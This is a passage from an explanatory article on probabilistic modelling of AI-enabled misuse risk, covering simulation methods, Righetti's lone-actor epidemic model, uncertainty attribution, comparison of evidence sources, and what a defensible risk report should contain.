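4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.

One draw might give 12 criminal groups, 250 attacks per group, a 5% chance of success and a loss of $400,000 per success, for a total loss of $60 million. The next might give a total of $9 million. The analyst sorts the totals from all the draws and reads off the quantiles.

The chance of success is itself a product of several steps. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before, so the product allows for steps that depend on one another. Sometimes an attacker has two routes and needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*, then:

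chance that at least one works = *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*

If two independent routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. If the same defence tends to stop both, the true figure could be as low as 30%. Murray and colleagues also give no probability to routes they left out of the model, which lowers their estimates.

The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. A single disastrous attack could push one year's losses far above the 95% quantile even if the model were right. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

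### Keeping each expert's answers together

In each draw, the computer takes all the factors from one expert because an expert's answers are often correlated. Someone who expects many attacks may also expect a larger share of them to succeed. For two invented pairs of experts, the table shows the average number of successes a year when the computer keeps each expert's answers together and when it mixes answers between experts.

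| Expert A | Expert B | Answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts, 1% succeed | 10,000 attempts, 10% succeed | 505 | 302.5 |
| 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed | 10,000 attempts, 1% succeed | 100 | 302.5 |

In the first row, mixing lowers the average by 40%. In the second row, both experts expect 100 successes a year and disagree only about how those successes come about. Mixing would produce results from 10 to 1,000, a range neither expert believes.

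Keeping the answers together works only if the same people estimate every factor. An analyst who estimates attempts from police data and success rates from a trial has to decide how the errors in the two estimates are related. Analysts usually assume the errors are independent.

### Righetti's model of a lone-actor epidemic

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, used this kind of simulation to estimate how much a particular trial result would change the risk of bioterrorism. His model covers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. In the model, an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

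He imagines a randomised trial in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates produce a virus in a laboratory, and a second trial in which AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The table shows his central values, with arrows where he changes them for this scenario.

| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
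|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could produce a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's results tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but his totals are consistent only if the row shows the share who succeed. He gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and assumes an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. In 100,000 simulated draws, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

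The ten-point rise among graduates accounts for only part of this increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that more people would try once they knew they were likelier to succeed. Multiplying his central values, and making one change at a time, gives totals close to his simulated ones:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
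| No AI | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial result alone would therefore triple the risk, and the rest of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's judgement about its side effects. Help with planning changes none of the inputs, because he assumes that two effects cancel. He reasons that better plans would raise the share of people who overcome practical obstacles, but that the people AI newly enables would be less able than those who could already do the work.

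The scenario is also more extreme than any trial result so far. The upper end of Active Site's interval for beginners using mid-2025 models was a gain of 6.9 percentage points, on easier tasks than Righetti's. His trial would last three months, but he estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three. If a trial keeps volunteers working longer than most attackers would, it may overstate both success rates.

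Righetti puts the expected deaths at 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion. These are medians of the simulated results. Calculating expected harm requires the mean, which is much higher because a few simulation runs give enormous losses. The 90% interval with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. If the results are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), a range that wide implies a mean about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

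### The reviewers and the weakest input

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. For the experts alone, the medians were 0.2% and 0.6%. Although these medians are similar, the reviewers disagreed so much on some inputs that one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap with another's.

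The reviewers had also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which may have anchored them. They had about five hours each, and the experts received $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. After estimating the inputs, they saw the overall figure the model calculated from their estimates and could give a different one, which several did. This step matters because people can accept every input and still think the model leaves out something important, such as how governments would respond to a first attack.

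The weakest input is the share of capable people who would try. For PhDs, Righetti's interval runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year, a factor of 100. Moving this input from the bottom of its range to the top, with everything else at its central value, raises the risk without AI from about 0.05% to 1.2%, which is a larger change than the effect of AI in his scenario.

Righetti based the estimate on rough comparisons. Records of people who pursued biological weapons include about two people in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate about ten times higher. In the earlier epidemic survey, some respondents gave figures as high as 100 per million for PhDs. With Righetti's other inputs, a rate that high would mean about two attempts a year by PhDs alone, and he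 suspects that some respondents misread the question.

Public records may also miss most attempts. Righetti reports that the United States has had about 0.3 known incidents a year involving the poison ricin, while some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year had such intentions. He thinks government agencies could estimate this number more precisely than outside researchers can, because they have private information.

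### Where the uncertainty lies

A simple calculation shows which input is worth studying. Suppose the yearly number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. The 90% interval for attempts runs from 1 to 100, a factor of 100, and the interval for the chance of success runs from 5% to 20%, a factor of 4. If the errors are independent and lognormal, their variances add on the log scale, and each variance is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the factor:

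attempts: (ln 100)² = 21.2

chance of success: (ln 4)² = 1.9

share of the variance from attempts: 21.2 / (21.2 + 1.9) = 92%

The interval for the total spans a factor of e^√(21.2 + 1.9), or about 123. The table shows how much the interval would narrow with better evidence.

| Evidence | Factor for attempts | Factor for success | Factor for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 123 |
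| A good trial of success rates | 100 | 2 | 105 |
| A perfect trial of success rates | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Better records of attempts | 10 | 4 | 15 |

Even a perfect trial would hardly narrow the range for the total. Correlated errors would make that range wider before the trial began. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithms, the top of the range would be about 230 times the bottom.

The uncertainty in Righetti's model is spread more evenly. For PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, the same method applied to his intervals attributes 60% of the variance to how many would try, about 35% to how many could succeed and 5% to whether a release would spread. In SaferAI's cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues find that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Common crimes leave more evidence of how often people attempt them, which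 may explain part of the difference.

Trials are much more useful for estimating a risk ratio than an absolute risk. If AI doesn't change the number of attempts, that number cancels out when the analyst divides the risk with AI by the risk without it. A regulator can therefore learn a lot from a trial of success rates about whether a model has doubled the risk, but little about whether the risk exceeds one in a thousand a year.

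### Comparing the sources

The table compares the main sources of estimates. The cost of a panel is for SaferAI's single ransomware model.

| Source | Quantity it can estimate | Cost | Main bias | Record against known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Any factor | About $10,000 and eight weeks | Ranges too narrow; members may share the same error | Fairly good for measurable quantities in ecology; most forecasters overestimated beginners in Active Site's trial |
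| Panel tested on seed questions | Any factor with similar seed questions | A panel's cost, plus finding and checking the seeds | Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare attacks | Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, none of them about AI misuse |
| Language models | Any factor | $11 to $76 and a few minutes for one risk model | Ranges too narrow; answers depend on which model the analyst uses | Within about 6 points on benchmark scores; untested on numbers of attackers |
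| Uplift trial | Chance of success, and time per attempt | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial | Volunteers, safe tasks and old models differ from real attacks | Measures its own task directly; nobody has checked a result against real attackers |
| Misuse records | Attempts, and harm per success | Low for public data; many of the best data are confidential | Unnoticed attempts, and safeguards that hold numbers down | The records are themselves outcomes, but rates can change within months |

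Nobody has a record of accurate estimates for catastrophic misuse, and the forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected run until 2030.

After getting cheap first estimates from language models, the analyst can spend the remaining money on the factors that contribute most to the uncertainty. A laboratory trial is worth paying for if the decision depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed, but access to investigators' records may be a better purchase if it depends on how many people would try.

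### What a defensible report contains

A report should first define an event that someone can later check. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe if the event is defined as harm from one interaction and dangerous if it is defined as any harm during a year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, a billion independent interactions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. For misuse, the definition must also specify who decides whether AI contributed and what evidence they need.

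The report should then describe the baseline in enough detail for another analyst to reproduce it. In SaferAI's models, "without AI" includes attackers who have an AI system too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. Much of the underlying data comes from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. A later analyst who used current attack rates as the baseline would include some of AI's effect in it.

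Readers need every expert's estimate as well as the combined distribution. A regulator who wants to be cautious might act on the 95% quantile, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules might use a low quantile. In Righetti's scenario, the 5% quantile with AI is 0.15%, the same as his central estimate without AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* treats both approaches as legitimate ways of handling uncertainty. The choice is a matter of policy, so the analyst should report both quantiles and leave the choice to decision-makers.

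If the experts answered seed questions, the report should give their scores beside their estimates, including the poor scores. If they didn't, the report should say so. The same applies to language models, whose scores should come from questions published after their training data ended.

Predictions are most useful as a test if the analyst registers them before the results exist. Murray and colleagues plan to do this for trials of AI-assisted hacking, and they also suggest checking their models against security companies' data. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve every task in a certain benchmark, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock up a victim's data and threaten to publish it. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large, but attributing it to AI would be harder because AI models and attacks change at the same time.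 Even so, a forecast of a tenfold rise is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that attacks will rise "significantly", which would fit almost any result.

Finally, the report should state how new evidence will change the estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a 25% chance that a model triples beginners' success rate and a 75% chance that it has no effect. A trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a significant result should raise the 25% to 84%, and a non-significant one should lower it to:

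0.25 × 0.20 / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 7%

If the question were whether the model doubles the success rate, and the trial had only a 39% chance of detecting a doubling, a non-significant result would lower the probability only from 25% to 18%. Writing these figures down before the trial prevents the analyst from dismissing an unwelcome result or treating a weak trial as proof of safety. The report should also include an expiry date for the estimate or list events that would require a new one, such as the release of a much more capable model.

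### The case against publishing one number

People tend to repeat a headline number, such as "AI raises the risk to 1% a year", without its range, which in Righetti's estimate runs from about a seventh of that figure to 13 times as much. Later panels may anchor on the published figure, and their agreement with it would then look like independent support. Jackson and colleagues say the field's methods rest on a small number of publications, so one mistaken assumption could spread widely.

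Analysts using similar models can also reach opposite conclusions. Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller, whose results on nuclear terrorism were very different, and a similar dispute about laboratory accidents. A precise total can hide the analyst's choices about the structure of the model. SaferAI's models, for example, hold defences constant, although companies that lose more money to attacks will probably spend more on preventing them.

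For some harms, the evidence may be too weak to support any official threshold. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the biological evidence could not support a numerical limit. In aviation, engineers can test parts and study millions of flights. This evidence allows American regulators to require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Attackers are harder to study, and they change their behaviour when defences improve.

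The main reply is that a developer's decision to release a model implies a view of the probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a company expects a release to bring $2 billion in benefits over a year, and the worst plausible misuse would cost $100 billion. If the company counts the whole loss as a cost, releasing the model makes sense only if it raises the chance of that misuse by less than 2 percentage points. A company that releases the model is acting as if the increase is below that threshold. Writing the estimate down lets outsiders challenge it.

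Early estimates can also be useful before they are accurate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full probabilistic study of reactor accidents. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked the study's numbers, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But two months later, the Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault rather than a large pipe break. AI risk models could likewise show which steps and assumptions matter most.

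These arguments support publishing the whole distribution and its inputs rather than a single headline figure. The analyst can then check whether the decision changes across the range. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the deaths that AI adds, and each death counts as a loss of $8.75 million, the value Righetti uses. At 1,000 added deaths a year, near the bottom of his range, the safeguard would be worth about $4.4 billion a year. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting anywhere in the range, so no best estimate is needed. If it costs $20 billion, it is clearly worth adopting at 12,000 deaths but not at 1,000, so the decision depends on inputs such as how many people would try to cause harm.
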